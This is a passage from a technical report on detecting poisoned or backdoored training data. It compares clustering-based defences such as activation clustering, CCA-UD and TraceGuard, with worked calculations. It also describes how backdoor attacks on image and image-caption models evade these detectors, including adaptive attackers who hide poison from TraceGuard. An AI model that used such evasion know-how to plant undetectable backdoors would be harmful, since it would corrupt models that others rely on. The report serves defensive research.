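These experiments concerned label noise, which CTRL detects by its high loss. But Hou and colleagues found that networks learn a backdoor with one target class very quickly, which gives the poisoned samples a low loss. A defender would therefore need a tuning set that contains actual poison, and random sampling may not supply enough. In the earlier example of 50 poisoned samples in 10,000, a random 10% would contain only about five (own calculation).

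### Fixing the features on unrelated data

A defender can avoid tuning on the suspect data by training the feature network on different data. Han and colleagues train the network for their method, SAGE, on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. They train it to place images with the same label close together, then freeze it, so an attacker who poisons the defender's dataset cannot influence the features. Training takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes another four minutes.

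SAGE then compares each training image with 22 verified ones, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. Its score for an image is a weighted share of poison among the verified images:

score = total weight of the verified poisoned images / total weight of all verified images

SAGE weights each verified image by exp(τ × similarity), where τ is learned during training. It removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. If all 22 verified images were equally similar to that image, its score would be 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, the average weight of the poisoned images must be ten times that of the clean ones (own calculation).

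Against three clean-label attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. When Han and colleagues drew SAGE's clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. SAGE was less successful against backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning.

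SAGE's approach to features would also suit clustering, although SAGE itself is not a clustering method and needs two confirmed poisoned samples, which most defenders lack. The defender could use clean data from elsewhere to choose the number of features and the length of training. However, a frozen network has never learned the attacker's trigger, so it may fail to detect a small sticker. A poisoned image would then stand out only if its content did not match its label. Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on attacks that keep the labels correct, so they did not measure how well frozen features expose false labels.

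### Planting a known trigger

A defender can also tune the clustering on known poisoned samples by planting them in a copy of the dataset. Suppose the defender pastes a blue dot onto 100 warning signs in the copy and relabels them as stop signs. The defender trains a network on the copy, clusters the "stop" class with various settings, and calculates each setting's detection F1 on the planted samples. The defender can then use the best settings to search the original data.

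The DynaCor method does something similar for label noise. According to Pickler and colleagues, it deliberately corrupts part of the dataset and trains a second network to recognise mislabelled samples from how the classifier's outputs change during training. They left it out of their benchmark because it adds many settings of its own.

The defender risks tuning for the wrong attack. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering found 99.5% of the poison when the trigger was a patch and none when it was a blended pattern. A defender who had planted only a patch would have seen no reason to change those settings. Planting several kinds of trigger, at several levels of contamination, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the attacker may use something the defender did not think of.

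Real poison in the same class can also distort the detection F1. If k-means isolates the attacker's samples instead of the planted ones, the score will be low even though the search found real poison. The defender should inspect the samples the search found before rejecting a setting.

### Searching for the highest silhouette

Choosing settings by silhouette score is unreliable because a long enough search will find a clear split even in a clean class. The method is tempting because it needs no planted or verified samples, and the defender only has to try many settings and keep the one that separates each class most clearly.

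Chen and colleagues published silhouette scores for ten clean classes, which averaged 0.09. Suppose one clean class's score varies around that average from setting to setting, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a defender flags any class that scores above 0.12. A single setting would give a false alarm 7% of the time. If the defender tries 50 settings and the scores are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one exceeds 0.12, and the highest score averages about 0.135 (own calculation). Scores from real settings are correlated, so the effect would be smaller.

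Some settings also raise the silhouette for reasons unrelated to grouping. When k-means cuts a single normal cloud, which has no groups, in half, the silhouette is only about 0.07 with ten components, as noted earlier, but about 0.55 with one (own approximation). A search that can choose the number of components will therefore tend to choose one component, whatever the data contain, so a defender should compare silhouettes only between settings with the same number of components.

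The silhouette score also depends on how the defender averages it. The usual score averages over all points, so a cluster with 5% of the points gets only 5% of the weight. Averaging within each cluster first, and then over the two clusters, gives each cluster half the weight. This choice resembles the one between accuracy and macro F1.

The table shows three invented splits of a class of 1,000 samples with ten features (own approximations). In the middle row, the poisoned samples are five standard deviations from the clean centre and half as spread out as the clean samples.

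| Split | Large cluster | Small cluster | Average over points | Average over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean class cut in half | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50 poisoned samples and 950 clean ones | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Two identical images and 998 others | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If the small cluster in the middle row were loose, with a silhouette of 0.10, the average over points would fall by only 0.03, while the average over clusters would fall by 0.27. The average over points therefore depends little on whether a small suspicious group is compact. But the average over clusters can favor a trivial split, as in the last row, where splitting off any pair of duplicates would score 0.50. K-means would rarely choose such a split, but other clustering algorithms might. It is safer to record the small cluster's own silhouette and size, and to ignore clusters below a minimum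 size fixed in advance.

### Guarding against false separation

Several checks can show whether a high silhouette score is more than the result of a long search. None of the studies discussed in this section tested them for choosing features in a poisoning search, so they are this report's suggestions.

The easiest check is to compare silhouette scores across classes. If the chosen setting gives nine classes a score near 0.09 and one class 0.21, that class is worth inspecting. If all ten score 0.20, the setting itself is probably the cause. This check works only when most classes are clean, so it would fail against an all-to-all attack, which poisons every class.

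A second check uses simulated clean data. The defender draws as many samples as the class contains from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, then repeats the entire search on them, including the choice of the best setting. Repeating only the winning setting would ignore the advantage of trying many. If the real class scores better than all of 99 such simulations, a single normal distribution would produce that result about 1% of the time. With ten clean classes, the chance of at least one such false alarm is still nearly 10% (own calculation).

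The simulation hides some attacks because the covariance of a poisoned class already includes the extra variance from the poison, which makes the simulated clouds longer and easier to split. Real clean classes are also not normally distributed, so day and night photographs of the same sign could pass the check as easily as poison.

Retraining the network from different random starting values also helps, because it shows whether the same samples end up in the small cluster each time. Suppose one run flags 150 samples in a class of 1,000 and another flags 160, with 140 in both. The overlap is 140 of the 170 samples flagged at least once, or 82%. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 24 samples, an overlap of 8% (own calculation). Low overlap suggests that the split is an accident of one training run. Even high overlap does not prove poisoning, because clean samples such as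 night photographs may also group together every time.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is an own suggestion, and no study discussed here has tested it as a whole.

1. Before looking at any silhouette, write down a short list of features to try, such as the last hidden layer, a middle layer, all layers combined and a network trained without labels. Use the same number of components for all of them, for example ten.
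2. Train the classifier until its accuracy on the given labels stops rising. Use macro F1 only to check that training has not gone badly wrong in some class.
3. Make a copy of the dataset and plant poison in it. Include a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, and samples from one class that are relabelled without any trigger. Plant each at 5%, 10% and 20% of a label.
4. Train a network on the copy and calculate the detection F1 for every combination of features and planted poison. Choose the features whose worst result is the best, since the attacker will not use the average trigger.
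5. Freeze all the settings. Train three networks from different starting values on the original data, and split every class with each of them.
6. For each class, record the small cluster's size and silhouette, how the class compares with the others, and how it compares with simulated clean data.
7. Keep the groups that beat the simulations and recur in at least two of the three networks, and look at 15 to 20 samples from each. Whether such a group is really poison is a separate decision.

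With ten or more classes, the defender can plant all nine combinations from step 3 in one copy, each under a different label. This cuts classifier training from twelve runs to four (own calculation), although nine backdoors in one network may behave differently from a single one. The defender can also use the planted samples to measure how small an attack the search can detect. If no setting finds the planted poison at 5%, finding nothing in the original data does not rule out an attack of that size.

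## How can a poisoned group be told from an innocent one?

k-means with k = 2 splits every class in two, and real classes have subgroups of their own, such as speed-limit signs photographed at night. A defender who has found a small, distinct group therefore still has to decide whether it is poison. The simplest rules look only at the size of the group or at how clearly it stands apart. Stronger ones test its effect on the classifier or have a person look at the samples.

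### A limit on cluster size

In a September 2026 preprint, Tamang tested a size rule on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST. The PneumoniaMNIST training set has 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. The attack pasted a white 3 × 3 pixel square near the corner of some images and gave them the target label, which was "airplane" for CIFAR-10 and "normal" for the X-rays. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset and trained five networks at each level for each dataset, 40 in total.

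For each class, the detector reduced the activations to ten components with PCA and ran k-means with k = 2. It flagged the smaller cluster only if that cluster held at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, it would have flagged a group in every class, poisoned or not.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of dataset | Contamination of target class | Attack success rate | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
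| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0% |

In the last row, the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time.

The third column explains why. Let p be the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q the share that the target class had before the attack. The attacker moves the poisoned samples into the target class from other classes, so the class grows to q + p, and

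contamination = p / (q + p)

Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images. Poisoning 10% of the dataset adds 5,000 mislabeled images to the 5,000 real airplanes, so ε is 0.10 / 0.20, or one half. The "normal" class is 25.8% of the X-rays, so poisoning 10% of that dataset gives an ε of only 0.28. For a clean-label attack, which moves no images between classes, the formula is p / q.

A 35% limit can work only while p is below about 0.54 × q, which is 5.4% of the dataset for CIFAR-10 and 0.54% for a dataset with 100 equal classes (own calculation). If ε is above 65%, the clean samples become the small cluster, and the rule flags them instead.

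Tamang did not inspect the clusters that the limit suppressed, and so describes this explanation for the missing flags as consistent with the data but unconfirmed. Other experiments support it. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, Activation Clustering found 99.54% of the poison from a patch trigger at the same contamination level, so k-means can separate such a class. A study of handwritten digits, described below, also found nearly perfect clusters that a size rule did not flag.

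### Innocent groups that pass the test

The detector made the opposite error in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10, where it flagged images although none were poisoned. It flagged 1,731 images (3.46% of the dataset) in one run and 1,499 (3.00%) in the other. The five runs used the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed. Tamang does not know the cause but suggests near-duplicate images or visual subgroups within a class. On the clean X-rays, the detector flagged nothing.

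A flagged cluster in CIFAR-10 can contain at most 1,750 images, or 35% of a clean class. The simplest reading of the two runs is that one class in each split unevenly, with 34.6% of its images in the smaller cluster in one run and 30.0% in the other (own inference). Deleting such a cluster would remove 3% of the dataset but about a third of the class.

No single size limit separates innocent clusters from poisoned ones, because their sizes overlap. A stricter limit of 25% would have prevented both false alarms, if this reading is right, but it would also have missed the X-ray attack at 28% contamination and the CIFAR-10 attack at 33%.

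A false alarm also becomes more likely as the number of classes grows. Two false alarms in 50 clean classes (ten classes in each of five runs) is a rate of 4%. At that rate, if classes are independent, a clean dataset with 100 classes would almost always produce at least one false alarm (own calculation). But two events are too few to estimate the rate well, and Tamang's network was small and reached only about 78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

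### The spectral detector in the same experiment

On CIFAR-10, the spectral method's AUC fell almost to chance as contamination rose, and Tamang does not explain why. The size limit cannot be the cause, because the spectral score does not use it.

Two effects together explain the numbers (own reading). The first is that Tamang replaced each raw score with its rank within its class, from 0 to 1, before calculating the AUC over the whole dataset. Even a perfect detector then gets an AUC below 1, because every clean class also has samples with high ranks. If half the airplane class is poisoned and the detector ranks all the poison at the top, the poisoned ranks run from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, so a random image from a clean class outranks a random poisoned one a quarter of the time.

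The second effect, derived earlier, is that the ratio of the poisoned centre's score to the clean centre's shrinks to 1 as ε approaches one half.

| Dataset and poisoned share | Ratio of the centres' scores | Highest possible AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 667 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays, 5% | 27 | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| X-rays, 10% | 6.6 | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
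| CIFAR-10, 5% | 4 | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1 | 0.778 | 0.545 |

The second and third columns are calculations made for this report. On the X-rays, the measured values are close to their maximum, so the detector ranked the poison nearly perfectly, and the apparent decline comes from the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the values imply AUCs within the airplane class of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58 (own calculation). The ratios of 100, 4 and 1 predict this order, including the sharp drop at the end, but do not explain why the last value is slightly above 0.50. This may be because the poisoned images, which come from nine classes, are more spread out along that direction and so have slightly larger squared distances on average.

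Combining the two detectors did not help with either error. In one version, Tamang flagged a sample only if it was in a flagged cluster and in the top 10% of its class by spectral score. On one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, clustering alone found all of them with no false alarms, while the combined rule found 145. The target class had 1,449 images, so the top 10% could include only 145 (own calculation). The combined rule still flagged images in the two clean CIFAR-10 runs where clustering had raised false alarms.

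### Silhouette thresholds

A defender can also flag a class by its silhouette score, for which Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such a threshold carries over from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10. They trained four kinds of network on clean images and recorded the highest silhouette score of any class.

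| Clean data and network | Highest silhouette |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits, as Chen and colleagues reported | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, compact ResNet | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.23 |

A threshold of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm on every CIFAR-10 network. The two ResNets differ only in the number of filters per layer, yet their highest clean scores are 0.23 apart.

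Xiang and colleagues then set the silhouette test's threshold for each network to the lowest value that produced no false alarm on clean data, an advantage that no real defender has. With the wide ResNet, the test still missed more than half of 18 attacks. As with the size limit, the decision rule failed even though the k-means clusters were mostly good. When the researchers specified the poisoned class, the method found 79% to 99% of the poison, and in 14 of the 18 attacks it removed at most 0.4% of that class's clean images.

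In one attack on the compact ResNet, k-means largely failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones. The smaller cluster contained 23% of the poisoned images and 42% of the clean ones. Xiang and colleagues attribute such failures to classes with several natural groups whose clean and poisoned samples lie close together.

### Checking for an oversized class

An attacker who poisons half of a class also doubles its size. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, use this clue in a rule they call bi-prototype purification. They designed it for a system that learns a series of tasks from new data, but a defender can apply the rule to any labelled set. It runs k-means with k = 2 on each class and keeps the whole class if two conditions hold:

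- the smaller cluster has more than 35% of the class, and
- the class has at most 1.5 times as many samples as the median class.

If either condition fails, the rule keeps the more spread-out cluster and marks the more compact one as suspicious, regardless of their sizes. This is because samples with the same trigger should lie closer together than clean samples do.

In the CIFAR-10 case with 10% poison, the airplane class has 10,000 images. The other nine classes have lost 5,000 images between them, so each has about 4,444, which is also the median. The limit is 1.5 × 4,444, or 6,667. The airplane class is well above this, so the rule splits it, although the simple size limit missed it (own calculation).

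When the classes start out equal, each condition catches attacks that the other misses. With ten equal classes, an attack on one of them pushes it over the size limit once ε reaches about 30%, before the smaller cluster passes 35% (own calculation). The protection is weaker when classes are unequal or few. With only two classes, the median class size is half the dataset. The "normal" X-ray class would have to grow from 1,214 to more than 3,531 images to count as oversized, at an ε of about 66%. The pneumonia class has 3,494 images without any attack, only 37 below the limit. The protection is also weaker when an attacker poisons every class equally, because no class then stands out.

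Treating the more compact cluster as suspicious is a separate risk. Lin and colleagues take their features from a large, frozen pretrained network, which has never learned the trigger. In these features, images from nine other classes that are mislabeled as airplanes may still resemble animals, cars and ships, and so be more spread out than the real airplanes. The rule would then correctly split the class but mark the real airplanes as suspicious (own inference). If the poisoned images all come from one class, their cluster is more likely to be the compact one.

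Lin and colleagues offer a proof that the two clusters match the clean and poisoned samples if the gap is large enough. However, they assume most of what they need to show by treating the centres that k-means finds as the averages of the truly clean and truly poisoned samples. The earlier calculations indicated that k-means can prefer a different split when the poison is rare.

The rule also does not prevent the false alarms in Tamang's clean runs. If the innocent clusters held 30.0% and 34.6% of their classes, they were below the 35% limit, so this rule would have marked a group in those classes too. A wrong mark does less harm here than in a method that deletes what it flags, because a later step in Lin and colleagues' system predicts new labels for the suspicious samples and returns to the training set those whose labels seem reliable.

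### Testing a group's effect on the classifier

A group's size and shape are indirect evidence, since samples are poisonous if they cause the classifier to learn a false rule. The retraining test by Chen and colleagues checks for this by training a new network without the group, and it must do so for every suspect group. Other methods test the existing network.

Cluster impurity, an earlier method by Xiang and colleagues, blurs the images in each group and checks whether the network changes its predictions. Blurring tends to destroy a small patch, so a stop sign with a sticker is classified as "stop" again, while a speed-limit sign photographed at night is still classified as a speed limit. The method cannot work when the trigger survives blurring. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) reports that its average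 AUC was 0.964 on digits with a small patch and 0.178 when the trigger was a gradual change of brightness across the image. Cluster impurity also fails on clean-label poison, which the network assigns to the same class with or without the trigger.

Guo and colleagues' own method, CCA-UD, has four steps.

1. Reduce the features of each class to two numbers per sample with UMAP and cluster them with DBSCAN. DBSCAN looks for dense regions, here points with at least 20 samples within a distance of 0.8, and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. It decides the number of clusters itself and treats isolated points as outliers, which the method counts as poison.
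2. Return to the full features and find the centre of each cluster. Subtract the average of verified clean samples from the same class. The result is the cluster's deviation.
3. Add this deviation to the features of verified samples from all the other classes, set any negative values to zero, and let the last layer of the network classify the results.
4. Treat the cluster as poisoned if the share that the network now assigns to the cluster's class exceeds a threshold.

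A hypothetical network with three features shows how the test distinguishes stickers from night photographs. The features measure, in order, how octagonal a sign is, how clearly it shows a number and how strongly it shows a sticker. Verified speed-limit signs average (0, 10, 0) and stop signs (10, 0, 0). The network classifies a sign as a speed limit when number + 3 × sticker is greater than octagon.

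- Night photographs of speed-limit signs have a fainter number and average (0, 7, 0). Their deviation is (0, -3, 0). Adding it to a stop sign gives (10, 0, 0) once the negative value is set to zero, and the network still answers "stop".
- The stickered stop signs average (10, 0, 8), so their deviation is (10, -10, 8). Adding it to a stop sign gives (20, 0, 8). Since 3 × 8 = 24 is greater than 20, the network now answers "speed limit", and the test marks the cluster as poison.

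The example also suggests a possible weakness in the test, because the deviation adds the octagon a second time, which works against the trigger. If the network gave the sticker a weight of 2, the backdoor would still work on real stickered signs (16 against 10), but the test would miss it (16 against 20). Guo and colleagues' results show little sign of this problem. Their CIFAR-10 tests included an attack from a single source class, and CCA-UD found 99.6% of the poison on average.

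An MNIST experiment compared CCA-UD with Activation Clustering at many levels of contamination, using each digit in turn as the target class. Each method's threshold was set to flag about 5% of verified clean samples, and for Activation Clustering that threshold was a limit on cluster size. The table gives results for a small patch trigger with false labels.

| Contamination ε | Size rule: poison found | Size rule: AUC over all thresholds | CCA-UD: poison found |
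|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.563 | 90.8% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 99.9% |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 0.001 | 100% |

At 35.9% poison, the size rule found nothing, but its AUC was 0.998. The clusters were almost perfect, and a higher size limit would have exposed the poisoned ones. At 55%, an AUC of 0.001 means that the clusters were again almost perfect, but the rule swapped clean and poisoned. Tamang's experiment lacked this evidence. At 5% and below, the low AUC suggests that k-means itself failed, as the theory predicts for rare poison, and no size limit could have fixed that.

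CCA-UD also works when clean classes contain natural subgroups. Guo and colleagues tested it on photographs of 12 people's faces, where pose and lighting vary widely and DBSCAN splits clean classes into several clusters. Nearly all of these clusters passed the centre test. The method flagged 0.2% of clean images and found 98.8% of the poisoned ones. It flagged more clean images on MNIST, where the 5% target would mean flagging 3,000 of 60,000 (own calculation).

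The comparison favours CCA-UD in two ways. CCA-UD uses verified samples to judge each cluster, while Activation Clustering normally needs none. Guo and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best in experiments where they knew which samples were poisoned, although they then used the same settings for every dataset.

Xiang and colleagues developed a test that needs no verified samples. For every pair of classes, it searches for a small change to the pixels. Adding the change to images of the first class should make the classifier assign at least 95% of them to the second, and subtracting it from images labelled as the second class should move as many as possible out of that class. Only a real trigger should do both with a very small change. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method treats it as the target and removes the images whose classification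 changes when it subtracts the change.

With the two ResNets, this test detected all 18 attacks and raised one false alarm on 12 clean networks. After the removal, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. But the test assumes a faint trigger. When Xiang and colleagues increased the strength of one pattern from 3 to 9 brightness levels out of 255, the share of poisoned samples it found fell from 97.2% to 71.3%.

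A misclassification caused by a small pattern does not prove poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 such weaknesses in 56 networks trained on clean data. One image classifier assigned 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's prediction from positive to negative for 90% of the tested reviews.

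CCA-UD is less exposed to this than a method that searches for patterns, because it tests only the directions in which real clusters deviate. But if a group of honest negative reviews mentioned the website Rotten Tomatoes, its deviation might include the effect of that name, and the test would then mark the group as poison (own inference). Although no attacker would have planted those reviews, the false alarm would still reveal a weakness that someone could exploit.

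### Looking at the samples

When the labels are false, a person can often identify the poisoned cluster quickly by looking at sample images. In the CIFAR-10 case, one cluster of the "airplane" class should show airplanes, and the other should show frogs, trucks and cats with a white square near the corner. The inspector needs no limit on cluster size, but has to look at both clusters, because at 50% contamination size does not indicate which one is poisoned. Viewing 15 images from each of the two clusters in every class means inspecting 300 images for ten classes and 3,000 for 100. With 100 classes, the defender would need one of the automatic tests to choose which classes to inspect first.

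Inspecting 15 random images from a cluster is enough to find the poison if at least half the cluster is poisoned, because the chance of seeing none is then at most about 1 in 30,000. But in the earlier calculation with 30 poisoned samples among 1,000, the best split put all 30 in a group with about 310 clean ones. A random sample of 15 from that group would contain no poison a quarter of the time (own calculations). The inspector would also have to recognise one or two wrong labels as an attack, although ordinary labelling mistakes look the same. A mark shared by the mislabelled images, such as a sticker, is stronger evidence of an attack than the wrong labels alone.

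Inspection also depends on the inspector's expertise. Anyone can see that a frog is not an airplane, but only a specialist could tell that a chest X-ray labelled "normal" shows pneumonia, and even a specialist might not be able to at the 28 × 28 pixels that Tamang used. A layperson might still notice that every image in the cluster has the same white square.

A group whose labels are all correct can still contain clean-label poison, which annotators mostly miss and the retraining test is likely to miss too. CCA-UD is still useful here because it tests the trigger's effect rather than whether the label is correct. On digits with a clean-label patch, it found at least 95% of the poison at every contamination level from 6.9% to 45%.

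## When do poisoned samples fail to form a visible group?

All of these tests apply only to a group that clustering has already found. Poisoned samples form such a group only if they lie far from the clean samples and close to each other, make up enough of the class, and are unusual in some way. Any of these conditions can fail. Even when the poison does form a group, the defender may miss it by looking at the wrong layer of the network or by picking the wrong cluster in a half-poisoned class. These two problems are easier to fix because the group exists.

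### No large gap

Clean-label poison can lie close to the clean samples because its images do show the labelled class. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, added distorted, correctly labelled images with a trigger to one class of CIFAR-10. The more they added, the more accurate the network became on clean images of that class. This suggests that the network learned both the trigger and ordinary features of the class from the poison.

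One way to measure separation is to set a cut-off that flags 5% of the clean samples and count how much of the poison it catches. If both groups are normally distributed, the cut-off catches 91% of the poison when their means are three standard deviations apart, 26% when they are one apart and 13% when they are half of one apart (own calculation). Flagging 5% of samples at random would catch about 5% of the poison.

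Some attacks are designed to reduce this separation, and they have defeated several clustering defences. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) tested five existing defences against three such attacks, which poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The backdoors worked on 66% to 86% of triggered images. Four of the defences had an AUC near or below 0.5. For one of these four, CCA-UD, no cut-off did better than flagging nothing.

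Their own defence is meant to create the missing gap. During training, it pulls together the features of images that share distinctive small details, then flags samples that look unusual compared with verified ones. It found essentially all the poison and flagged at most 0.3% of the clean images. However, the researchers used their knowledge of the poison to choose every method's cut-off.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring how unusual a sample is when collections of captioned images contain poison that looks clean. Single-modality density measures how close a sample is to its nearest neighbours, using only the images or only the captions. Cross-sample features relate images to captions. One of them measures how well an image's caption matches the captions of the ten most similar images. A stop sign captioned "speed limit" would match badly, because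 most of its neighbours would have captions about stop signs. Another feature measures how often a phrase recurs across all the captions.

Li and colleagues built five published attacks in three strengths each. They varied the strength by weakening the false association that a model learns from the poisoned samples, while keeping the number of those samples fixed. The stronger the attack, the further the poisoned samples were from the clean data in the cross-sample features. The last two columns of the table give the share of poisoned samples found in the strongest version of each attack at a 5% false-positive rate.

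| Attack | Success, weakest version | Success, strongest version | Found by combined density | Found by best cross-sample feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 8.0% | 69.8% | 5% | 28% |
| Shadowcast | 10.0% | 97.2% | 0% | 90% |
| MP-Nav | 9.0% | 94.3% | 0% | 80% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.4% | 79.9% | 2% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 10.0% | 100% | 7% | 58% |

The combined density never caught more than 7% of the poison. For normally distributed groups, that would correspond to a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation (own calculation). But image density alone caught 75% of the MP-Nav poison, so measuring one modality can sometimes help. The last column somewhat overstates what a defender could achieve, because the best of the six features differs between attacks and a defender would not know which to use.

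Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, therefore combines all six. It ranks the samples in several ways, selects those near the top of several rankings, and refines the selection using shared phrases or sharp drops in the feature values. Across 19 attack settings, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data.

### No single group

Poison that uses several triggers is harder to isolate, even when every poisoned sample lies far from the clean ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 samples in a class are poisoned, and the samples with each trigger are centred five standard deviations from the clean centre. If all 100 share one trigger, the best split into two clusters puts them with about seven clean samples. If half have one trigger and half another, and the two sets lie in perpendicular directions from the clean centre, the best split puts nearly all the poisoned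 samples in a cluster with about 110 clean ones (own calculation, assuming normal distributions).

Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they put several attacks into one collection of 100,000 image-caption pairs, of which 600 were poisoned. TraceGuard had found all the poison from a patch trigger and from an attack called BadCLIP++ when each was alone. With both present, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.67% of the patch poison. With two more attacks added, it found almost none of the BadCLIP++ poison but at least 90% of the poison from each of the other three. TraceGuard removes only one suspicious set, which may not cover every attack.

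A defender could repeat the search after removing the first group, but the second search would begin with whatever poisoned samples the first search missed, and each round would remove more clean data.

### Too few samples

A backdoor may need far fewer samples than a clustering search does. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) cites work by Souly and others suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can manipulate a language model, whatever the size of the model or its training data. For k-means, the poison's share of the data matters more than the number of poisoned samples. By the formula given earlier, the gap needed to detect 250 poisoned samples rises from 3.7 standard deviations among 5,000 clean samples to 16 among 100,000 (own approximation).

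A filter can find most of the poisoned samples and still miss enough for the attack to work. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still worked. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data. Attack success was 79%, compared with 81% without filtering. When they also removed the missed samples, attack success fell to 1.6%. The published percentages imply about 900 poisoned samples, so roughly 78 missed samples were enough to sustain the attack (own calculation).

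In another test, Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison. TraceGuard found all the poison when it made up 20% of the data and none at any of four rates below 5%, although TraceGuard discarded 10% of the data each time. Scarcity alone cannot explain these misses, because TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main comparison, where it made up only about 0.3% of the data (own calculation). More poison did not always make detection easier. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor, the share found fell from 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 3.4% at 20%.

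### Nothing unusual in any one sample

Associative poisoning, which Mohus and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. It targets generative models. Each poisoned sample is ordinary, so the change is visible only in the dataset as a whole.

The example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attack replaces men without high cheekbones by women without them, and replaces an equal number of women who have high cheekbones by men who have them. The table shows the most extreme version (the values in the "after" column were calculated for this report).

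| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men with high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |
| Men without high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
| Women without high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |
| All men | 42% | 42% |
| All people with high cheekbones | 45% | 45% |

This version replaces 70,170 images, or 58% of the training set, so the overall change is large even though each replacement is inconspicuous. A weaker association would need fewer replacements.

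Mohus and colleagues trained ten generative models on clean data and ten on poisoned data. The association between the two features was significantly stronger in images from the poisoned models. The share of people with high cheekbones did not differ significantly (p = 0.315). However, that share ranged from 6% to 51% across models, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The same change in a classifier's training data would probably make a search within one class fail. Before the attack, 31% of the men have high cheekbones, so this yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.21. After it, all of them do, and the variance is zero. Other kinds of poison add variance to a class, but this one makes the class more uniform and removes one of its natural subgroups (own inference).

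A defender could look for the attack by checking how often each pair of features occurs together, which for 40 features means 780 pairs (own calculation). The defender would also need to know the correct frequencies, and an attacker could choose features that nobody has recorded. Mohus and colleagues conclude that no existing defence is equipped for this attack.

### Does harmful poison have to leave a trace?

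Li and colleagues argue that a small set of poisoned samples must push the model in a common direction, or it could not outweigh the clean data. They approximate the attack's total effect as a sum of contributions from shared patterns, such as a trigger or a false association. Let κ be the smallest effect that counts as a success, p the poisoned share of the dataset, n the number of patterns and R everything that the approximation leaves out. If R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, then

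largest contribution of any pattern ≥ (κ - |R|) / (p × n)

At least one pattern must therefore affect training. Separation also grew with attack strength. Together, these results make it plausible that an attacker cannot hide poison completely without weakening it.

However, the inequality does not prove that a defender can see the pattern. With 100 patterns instead of one, the guaranteed minimum is a hundred times smaller. The inequality also concerns the effect on the trained model, whereas TraceGuard measures similarity using separate, pretrained networks. When Li and colleagues swapped one of these networks for another, the share of the same BadCLIP++ poison they found fell from 100% to 1%. They describe the link between effect and visibility as an empirical prediction.

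The experiment on attack strength is limited because, for most of the attacks, the researchers weakened the poison by reducing the association between source and target, which is close to what several of the features measure. Strength and separation should therefore rise together. An attack built differently might stay strong with less separation (own inference).

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. One adapted version of BadCLIP++ reduced the share of poison found to 1%, but hiding the poison made the attack much less effective, with its success rate without filtering falling from 87% to 8%. An adapted version of the Text-Guided Backdoor became much harder to detect without a similar loss. TraceGuard found only 13% of its poison, and its average success rate without filtering was 34%, compared with 26% for the original. The results varied a lot between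 training runs, so the increase may be chance.

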